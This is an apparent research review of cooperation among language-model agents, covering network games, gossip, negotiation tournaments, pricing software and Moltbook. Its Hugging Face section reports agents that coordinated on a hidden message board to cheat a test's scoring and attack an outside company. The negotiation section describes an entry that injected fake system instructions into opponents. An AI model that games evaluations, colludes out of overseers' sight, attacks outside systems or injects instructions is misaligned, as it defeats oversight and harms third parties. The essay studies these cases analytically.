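The main obstacle is the agent's memory. If an agent with four neighbours remembers only the last round, including its own move, and only counts cooperators, it can face ten situations, which take 2,000 queries at 200 each. If it tracks which neighbour did what, it can face 32 situations when it remembers one round, 1,024 when it remembers two and 32,768 when it remembers three. Testing three rounds of memory would take more than six million queries. The method is therefore practical for agents that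 see a short summary of their neighbours' behaviour. For agents that read a long history and treat each neighbour separately, an experimenter would first have to find out which parts of the history affect their moves.

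## Language models that choose their partners

A language model on a fixed network can respond to a defecting neighbour only by changing its own moves. If it can also cut the link or look for another partner, it has the option that sustained cooperation among people on changing networks. Little is known about whether language models use that option well. Most of the direct evidence comes from three experiments with between eight and 100 agents, using small models or models that their makers have since replaced. None of them compares agents that can leave with otherwise identical agents that can't, the comparison that showed the benefit for people.

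There is also some reason to doubt that the human results apply to language models. Being able to keep a good partner matters most to an agent that behaves differently when it expects to meet that partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Most of the models didn't show a drop that large. Gemma's rate fell from 93% to 88%, Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50% when its partners changed.

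### Keeping, cutting and adding links

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, put eight agents on a network that could change. Each agent began with $1 and played 16 rounds without knowing how many there would be. To cooperate, an agent paid 5 cents for every neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. It had to make the same move with all its neighbours, and to defect if it couldn't afford to pay for all of them.

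After each round, agents could change their links. The program picked either one of an agent's neighbours, which the agent could keep or remove, or a stranger, which it could add or skip. The prompts instructed the agent to base this decision on the other player's previous move.

The agents ran on four small, freely available models. In the single-model runs, all eight agents used the same model, and in the mixed runs, each model controlled two agents. The agents started in a small-world network, a hub network with a few well-connected agents, or a random network, where links are assigned by chance. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

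| Model | Small-world, mixed | Hub, mixed | Random, mixed | Small-world, single | Hub, single | Random, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 97% | 97% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mistral | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 53% | 81% | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 28% | 31% | 37% | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| All four | 66% | 70% | 76% | – | – | – |

The choice of model affected cooperation more than the network did. In every setting, Mistral and Llama 3 cooperated almost all the time, while Phi-3 defected in most rounds.

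The wording of the instructions also made a large difference:

| Prompt | Cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| General, with no stated goal | 65% | 2.86 |
| Maximise your own wealth | 89% | 3.40 |
| Maximise society's wealth | 93% | 3.59 |

Surprisingly, the selfish prompt raised cooperation almost as much as the public-spirited one. Perhaps cooperating earns the most when neighbours can drop a defector, and the models inferred this. Or perhaps any mention of wealth makes a model give more weight to the fact that cooperation turns 5 cents into 10. Running the same prompts on a fixed network would help separate these explanations, because the first predicts a smaller effect when agents can't drop their neighbours.

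Fardnia and colleagues do not report how often each model removed neighbours that had defected or neighbours that had cooperated. In the mixed runs on the small-world network, however, the average agent ended with 6.5 of the seven possible neighbours, so 26 of the 28 possible pairs were linked. The two Phi-3 agents defected in 72% of rounds, but even if both missing links had been theirs, they would still have had more than five neighbours each on average. The other agents therefore did not isolate the worst defectors. Agents did have chances to change their links, since the average number of neighbours on the random network doubled from 2.5 to 5, but they seem to have used them mainly to add partners.

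In the single-model runs, groups of Mistral or Llama 3 agents gained links and groups of Gemma 3 agents lost them. Agents that drop defectors would produce this result, but it could also arise if a generally agreeable model answers "cooperate", "keep" and "add" more readily, whatever its neighbours have done.

### Whether random networks raise cooperation

Fardnia and colleagues conclude that the random network dramatically improved cooperation. But the three networks also differed in how many partners each agent had, and that difference explains the ranking just as well.

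| Starting network | Neighbours at the start | Neighbours at the end | Cost of cooperating at the start | Cooperation in mixed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 6.25 | 6.5 | 31 cents | 66% |
| Hub | 3.5 | 5.75 | 17.5 cents | 70% |
| Random | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 cents | 76% |

An agent with more neighbours pays more each time it cooperates, so it can run out of money sooner. If all its neighbours defect, an agent with six neighbours can afford to cooperate for three rounds before the rules force it to defect, while an agent with two can afford ten. This restriction probably mattered little in the mixed runs, where most agents received more than they paid. It could have mattered in the all-Gemma runs on the small-world network, where only 19% of moves were cooperative. An agent that always cooperated in those runs would have paid about 31 cents a round and received about 12.

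The network names are also not very informative with only eight agents. The small-world network started with 25 of the 28 possible links, so it was nearly complete and had hardly any room for a pattern of local clusters and shortcuts. Most of the difference between the networks also came from one model, Gemma 3, which cooperated 37 points more on the random network than on the small-world one in the mixed runs. Phi-3 cooperated 9 points more and Mistral 6 points more, while Llama 3 cooperated 10 points less.

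A fair test would start all three networks with the same number of links, say 12, and vary only the arrangement. Until someone runs that test, the results suggest at most that some small models cooperate more when they have fewer partners to give to. GPT-4 had shown a similar tendency on fixed ring networks.

### Moving towards and away from others

Agents can also choose partners by moving. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents on a square plane 500 units wide, whose opposite edges join. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within 50 units. At each of 500 steps, it chose whether to cooperate with all these neighbours or defect against all of them, and it could travel up to 20 units in any direction.

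The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2, and they shrank with distance, so a close partner mattered more than a distant one. An agent with no neighbours earned 0, which is better than the −1 from mutual defection. An agent could therefore safely escape a defector by moving away, but it might also leave cooperators behind, as people did in the grid experiment.

All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and could always see their neighbours' current moves. Hishiki and colleagues varied how many earlier encounters with each neighbour the prompt listed, from none to three. In the main experiment, they also gave every agent random scores on five personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism.

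| Earlier encounters listed | Cooperation, with personalities | Neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation, without | Neighbours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | 96.2% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 | 83.4% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.7 | 75.0% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.5 | 50.9% | 7.1 |

Without memory, agents with personalities gathered into a large, stable cluster of cooperators. When they remembered one encounter, clusters formed and collapsed repeatedly. When they remembered three, they soon spread out and defected, ending up slightly further apart than if they had been scattered at random, which would give each agent about 3.1 neighbours.

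A longer memory seems mainly to have made agents hold past defections against their neighbours for longer, although in theory it also gives them more ways to combine forgiveness with punishment. Half the agents started as defectors, and the program flipped 3% of all moves at random. The record of an encounter also stayed in the prompt until newer encounters with the same agent replaced it, even if the two had long been apart. If an agent had 17 cooperative neighbours and saw only their current moves, an average of about 0.5 neighbours would appear to defect because of random flips. If it also saw the three previous moves, the average would rise to about two.

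Hishiki and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasons the agents wrote down. They used a separate program to rate the tone of sentences about the past from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 with memory of three encounters. A similar decline appeared in the first 30 steps, from +0.49 to −0.09, which they take as a sign that the model itself interprets a longer history more negatively. But many of the agents had defected in those steps, so the more negative tone may have been accurate.

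Assigning personalities to the agents made the decline in cooperation much steeper. Agents cooperated more if they were more agreeable and less if they were more neurotic, so a population with random traits always contained some agents inclined to defect, and the others could remember what they had done. Without assigned personalities, cooperation fell from 83% to 51% as memory lengthened to three encounters, although this condition had only three runs per memory length, compared with ten in the main experiment. The number of neighbours stayed at about seven, so these agents were evidently not moving away from defectors fast enough to isolate them.

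Some of the movement may not have been a choice of partners. Cooperators tended to move towards the upper right and defectors towards the left. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that the model favours certain directions when its situation looks good or unclear. Cooperators that all move in the same direction will stay together even if none of them is following another.

The current results cover only Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they can't show whether models differ in how they use memory. An earlier version of the paper included results for Gemma 3, Google's small open-weight model, but Hishiki and colleagues removed those results until they can validate them.

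### What an agent can know about a partner

An agent choosing a partner can draw on its own experience, on what others report, or on the partner's identity, such as the model it runs on. The cooperation rates from the mixed small-world runs give an idea of how useful each source is, if we assume that a stranger is equally likely to run on any of the four models and that each model cooperates at random at its own average rate.

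| What the agent knows about the stranger | Chance that it cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% |
| It defected in its last round | 39% |
| It cooperated in its last round | 80% |
| It cooperated in its last three rounds | 92% |
| It runs on Llama 3 | 97% |
| It runs on Phi-3 | 28% |

An agent's own experience is its most direct evidence about a partner, but it has none with a stranger, so hit-and-run defectors can exploit one partner after another. Truthful reports from other agents provide the missing evidence. One round that an agent saw for itself and two that others reported are as informative as three rounds of its own. Reports that praise everybody provide no information about which partners will cooperate.

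In this example, the agent learns more from the name of a partner's model than from three rounds of good behaviour, and the name is available before the first meeting. But the name indicates only the model's average behaviour under particular conditions. Gemma 3's cooperation rate ranged from 19% to 81% depending on the network and the other agents, and a change of prompt could alter any model's rate. A partner might also lie about which model it runs on. Earlier experiments showed that models respond to this kind of information about a partner. Qiu's agents followed stereotypes about their partners' personality labels, and several of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated once they were told that a partner was similar enough. In both cases the experimenters assigned the partners, so the results show how models treat a partner with a given label, not whom they would pick.

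### Gossip and written reputations

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let models choose partners using records they wrote themselves. Their 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini and started without links. Some had instructions to favour the common good and others to favour themselves. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in words, scored it between −1 and 1, and decided whether to keep it as a future partner. It also wrote an assessment of its own reputation. If it had a strong reaction to the encounter, it could tell a third agent about it.

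The team tested this system in the prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table gives the average cooperation rate, or its equivalent, over the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
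| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperators formed dense clusters and defectors ended up with few links. Removing gossip caused only a small loss, which suggests that the agents relied mostly on their own experience. An agent could not form a link with someone it had only heard about, so gossip was useful mainly as a reason to drop an existing partner. But about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, such as praise for another agent's "perspective on the program", which gave listeners no reason to cut a link.

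It is less clear whether choosing partners caused the rise in cooperation from 9% to 93%. The reputation system also made each agent reflect on how others saw it, a step Ren and colleagues included to encourage good behaviour. An agent might cooperate after writing about its own reputation even if it could not choose its partners. To test this, an experimenter would have to keep the written reputations but assign partners at random.

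In CoopEval, where partners were random, models made poor use of reputation records. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with gossip in a similar setting. Its agents meet in random pairs, and no pair meets twice. One agent, the donor, decides whether to give up c so that the other, the recipient, gains b. The recipient then posts a public comment about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In its next encounter, the donor becomes the recipient. Agents can't avoid bad partners, but they can refuse to help them when acting as donors.

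In theory, gossip is enough to support cooperation. An agent that helps loses c now but gains b in the next round if others help only agents with a clean record. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if δb is at least c, the same condition as for two partners that keep meeting. Without gossip, a selfish agent has no reason to help, and the models mostly didn't. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report that gossip consistently raised cooperation across eight models, and that agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. They also found that agents could discount false gossip by checking it against their own experience.

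*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) examines how far gossip should travel, but simulates learning agents instead of language models. The 15 agents learn by a form of Q-learning with neural networks, and play the prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five that change every round. They form opinions of the agents they play with and pass these opinions on truthfully. Agents with reputations learned to cooperate in about 95% of rounds, while agents without them learned to defect. How widely the gossip spread made little difference, probably because each agent soon met most of the others.

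These agents did not choose partners, and cooperating could have earned them more reward even if every other agent ignored reputations. Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward in every round. An agent that steadily cooperates can raise its reputation to nearly 1, while one that keeps exploiting cooperators drives it towards −1. That difference of nearly 2 points a round is larger than the 1 point an agent always gains by defecting in this game.

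How far gossip spread mattered more in a second game, in which agents moved around a grid to harvest apples that regrow. Agents could also temporarily remove one another from play, which resembles refusing a partner because a removed agent cannot take part. When every agent heard every opinion, agents aimed more of these removals at those with bad reputations and harvested the most apples, but they shared the harvest less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation may have been removed repeatedly, which would limit its chances to repair that reputation. Gossip within a small radius kept most of the benefit without making the sharing less equal.

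### Walking away from a negotiation

The largest body of evidence on agents that refuse one another comes from bargaining. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then bargained with one another in 180,098 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2026.

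Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the deals they completed, warmer agents earned slightly less and more dominant agents earned more. In an earlier draft, based on about 120,000 of the negotiations, the researchers estimated that increasing a prompt's warmth from 0 to 100 raises the chance of a deal between buyer and seller from about 55% to 73%. In negotiations over several issues, they estimated that the same change adds about 260 points to an agent's average earnings, although it lowers earnings by about 60 points in each completed deal. These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways.

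One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to lie, threaten and win at any cost. According to the paper's announcement (GlobeNewswire, 2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many deals failed. "Therapist 2.0", which had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get a good price, did well at both making deals and claiming value.

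Some negotiations may have failed because neither side gave way before time ran out, rather than because one side chose to leave. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

Refusing a single deal also differs from cutting a lasting tie. Suppose a harsh partner offers an agent 2 points and a fairer one would offer 3. In a single negotiation with no other partner available, the agent should accept, because refusing leaves it with nothing. If it expects 20 more rounds of trade and can look for someone else, staying earns 40 points, while leaving earns 3 points for each round that remains after the search, so it should leave if the search takes no more than six rounds. The negotiators in the competition were in the first situation, because the organisers matched every agent with every other regardless of what had happened before. Refusing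 a poor offer there could punish a ruthless agent, but could not lead to a better partner.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal. A side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other treats it badly.

When an opponent refused a deal in the competition, the ruthless agent lost only that deal and met its next opponent with a clean record. If a partner had cut ties with it, it would have lost every later deal with that partner. An entry called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents fake system instructions that tricked them into revealing their best offers. It claimed more value than any other agent in the earlier draft's results, but its opponents' satisfaction with it was among the lowest 4%. In a single encounter, their dissatisfaction could hurt it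 only in the rankings, which counted opponents' ratings as well as value. If the agents had met repeatedly and been free to choose their partners, those opponents could have stopped dealing with it.

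## Deployed agents

In the experiments above, researchers set the payoffs and decided which moves counted as cooperation. With deployed agents, researchers must infer from an agent's behaviour what it stood to gain and whether it was responding to a partner. Pricing software is the best-measured case because a seller's earnings can be estimated from its prices and costs.

### Petrol stations in Germany

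Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. About 30% of stations changed on several measures of pricing behaviour within four weeks, mostly in mid-2017, and the researchers treated these as adopters.

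A station might buy the software because its local market is already changing, so a simple comparison of margins could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a chain's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. Headquarters' decisions are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station, but a chain that buys pricing software may change its pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

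Assad and colleagues found that margins rose at adopting stations that had local competitors, but not at those without any. In two-station markets, their 2020 working paper found no change in margins when one station adopted and a 28% rise when both did. Better demand forecasts are unlikely to explain this pattern, because stations without competitors should have gained from them too.

Retaliation could explain this, with undercutting as the equivalent of defection. Suppose undercutting a neighbour earns a station an extra €30 an hour until the neighbour responds, and the price war that follows costs it €10 an hour for 12 hours. If the neighbour takes six hours to respond, the station gains €180 and loses €120. If the neighbour has software that responds within an hour, the station gains €30 and loses €120. A station with the software can still profit by undercutting a slow neighbour, so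 neither station has a reason to undercut only if both respond quickly. Petrol stations also can't move away from their neighbours, so they expect to keep competing with them.

But the same calculation applies if a programmer wrote a rule to match any price cut, so the margins do not show that the software learned to retaliate. The software might also have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable, as simulated pricing agents might. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article on the same study, discusses another possibility, that competing sellers use the same supplier and its software coordinates their prices, which would require no retaliation. Clark and Ershov conclude only that adoption may have softened competition. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which supplier each station used and how its rivals responded to individual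 price cuts.

Whatever the cause, buyers pay for this kind of cooperation. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in that margin would mean drivers paid about 2 cents more per litre.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although the agents were not in commercial use, nobody had designed their interactions as a game, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

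The most detailed outside account of how the agents cooperated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. Over six days, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

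Many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as intended. Agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software system, and about 1,200 agents used it as a message board. They began by asking for help, then increasingly shared ideas and files, many about ways to cheat the test's scoring. They divided up the work, created mailboxes and agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing a plan. Some passed on their notes shortly before their runs ended. Coordination sometimes failed, and some agents complained that others had overwritten their work.

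About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's transcripts cover only those that used the board, so the share that joined is not a cooperation rate for the whole test.

Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that could help the others. One, which METR calls EARLY[big], had a large computing budget left and worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance of success. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed after reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero. Another, KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. After another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it appears to have gone ahead, citing fairness and the value to others. A third agent, 49903, proposed a risky kind of experiment that several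 others tried, but cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its score seemed greater than the benefit. METR did not confirm how the first two cases ended.

It is unclear how much these agents thought they were giving up. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer obtained improperly. According to METR, this belief was probably wrong, because OpenAI had not used the check the agents feared. An agent with a 30% chance of success makes a real sacrifice if it ends its run for an experiment that would raise the chances of 700 other agents by one percentage point each, or seven extra successes in total. But if it believes its own chance is already zero, it doesn't think it is giving anything up, so its choice is weak evidence of altruism.

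Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), and stresses that they are only hypotheses:

- **Persuasion.** Developers train models to be agreeable, so agents may give in when others press them.
- **Human writing.** The models learned from text full of examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice.
- **Shared training goals.** Some training rewards a group of agents for a joint result, which may teach them to accept a loss that helps the group.

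Persuasion fits the behaviour of EARLY[big] and KAM1196A, which both hesitated until others pressed them. It fits less well for the agents that took up 49903's idea soon after it was proposed, before the recruitment drive that METR describes. Shared training goals have some support, because a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate the causes of the behaviour. The influence of human writing is harder to test because every language model learns from it. About 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased model, so they may have behaved this way because of a quirk of that model or because their partners were copies.

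It is also unclear whether the agents faced a prisoner's dilemma. They had similar goals, since a general way to fool the scoring would have helped them all. Posting a discovery had little downside and could bring useful replies, so sharing may have been in an agent's own interest regardless of what the others did. METR noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades, which would be remarkable in a prisoner's dilemma but not if sharing was the selfish choice. The lack of observed free-riding also leaves little evidence of how the agents would have treated a free-rider.

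The agents' stated reasons don't settle why they joined the attack. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour. The classifiers tagged 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or reciprocate. Many agents received several tags. METR did not check these tags in detail. The classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents on the board, and METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

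### Social networks for AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are meant to post, comment and vote, though people can watch. Several teams have measured its *reciprocity*, the share of links from one agent to another that the second agent returns.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Form Without Function*, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Feng, Huang and colleagues (*MoltNet*, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also give figures for reciprocity.

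| Study | Reciprocity on Moltbook | Figure given for people online |
|---|---|---|
| *The Moltbook Illusion* | 1.1% | 20–30% |
| Feng and colleagues | 2.9% | – |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 3.3% | 22–60% |
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | 19.7% | 30–70% |

The range is probably wide partly because the studies define a link differently. Suppose agent A comments on B's post and B replies to the comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* counts replies to any content, so this exchange creates a link in each direction. *The Moltbook Illusion* counts only comments on posts, so the link stays one-way unless B also comments on one of A's posts. Still, every figure is below the human range beside it. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also found fewer mutual links among groups of three agents than in a random baseline.

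Low reciprocity on Moltbook does not mean that the agents are uncooperative. A comment takes an agent almost no effort and may not benefit the recipient, and a hostile reply counts as much as a helpful one. The way most agents run also makes it hard for them to reciprocate. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, they typically check the site every 30 minutes, follow a list of instructions from the site, and keep no memory between sessions. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until the site made it an explicit step in the list. Among agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the study ended, so many of them had no later opportunity to return a comment.

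Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied the site's first week and also found that agents rarely interacted in both directions. He warns that the site's ranking of posts, its limits on activity or the agents' schedules could produce the same pattern. People may also be responsible for some of the activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* describes 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", apparently a trade in upvotes. They came from accounts that posted at very irregular intervals, unlike the accounts in groups where most posts came from autonomous agents.

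Agents sometimes objected to bad behaviour. When automated posts about trading a digital token flooded the site, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing them in other communities, and 305 of those were complaints. But agents rarely punished bad posts with downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes on posts.

Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to disengage from hostile content instead of escalating, which is the closest thing to a measure of agents leaving bad partners. But agents on Moltbook seldom continue any conversation, and only 0.5% of discussions included replies to replies. To show that hostility drives agents away, researchers would need to compare how agents respond to hostile comments with how they respond to otherwise similar friendly ones.

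Chirper.ai, an older network for AI agents, is better suited to studying partner choice. Its agents can follow and unfollow one another and have a record of their own past actions (*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, 2026). *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a year of posts and follow relations from about 70,000 of these agents. Researchers could use dated records like these to test whether agents are more likely to unfollow those that have been hostile to them.

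Studies of how deployed agents choose partners have to allow for the shape of the network. In *AI-Gram* (2026), a study of agents that share images, linked agents had more similar styles than unlinked ones, but the structure of the existing network explained the links better than style or captions did. Agents may therefore appear to choose similar partners when they are mostly linking to whoever is already close to them in the network.

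### Records that would reveal a strategy

To read a strategy from an agent's behaviour, researchers need more than a list of its moves. The three best-documented cases each lack something important:

| Record needed | German petrol stations | Hugging Face incident | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program made each move | Inferred from pricing | Known for most agents | Uncertain, and people may intervene |
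| What the agent had seen | Not recorded | In the transcripts, with gaps | Posts are public, but not what each agent read |
| What the agent stood to gain | Estimated from margins | Only the agents' stated beliefs | Undefined |
| How it responds to defection | Visible only in combined margins | Few clear cases | Hard to tell from ordinary silence |

Researchers also need a record of the options an agent had but did not take. Without it, they cannot tell whether a silent agent refused to answer, never saw the message, or was unable to reply. They also cannot tell whether an agent stayed with a partner by choice or because it could not leave.

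Rare defections also make it harder to estimate how often an agent forgives. An estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points requires about 100 occasions on which a partner exploited the agent. If partners defect in 1% of rounds, that takes about 10,000 rounds. Even with that much data, a researcher can mistake a shared cause for a response. Two petrol stations that raise their prices after the same increase in wholesale costs may seem to be copying each other.

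An experiment can avoid both problems by changing one partner's move and leaving everything else the same, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a simulated seller to cut its price. With language models, researchers could restore the exact text an agent had seen, replace a partner's cooperation with defection, and ask the agent for its next move many times. Baumann and Starnini point out that a language-model agent given the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population.

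Training records would help explain why an agent has a particular strategy. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether they can trace misbehaviour to specific training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not cover training, and METR could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.
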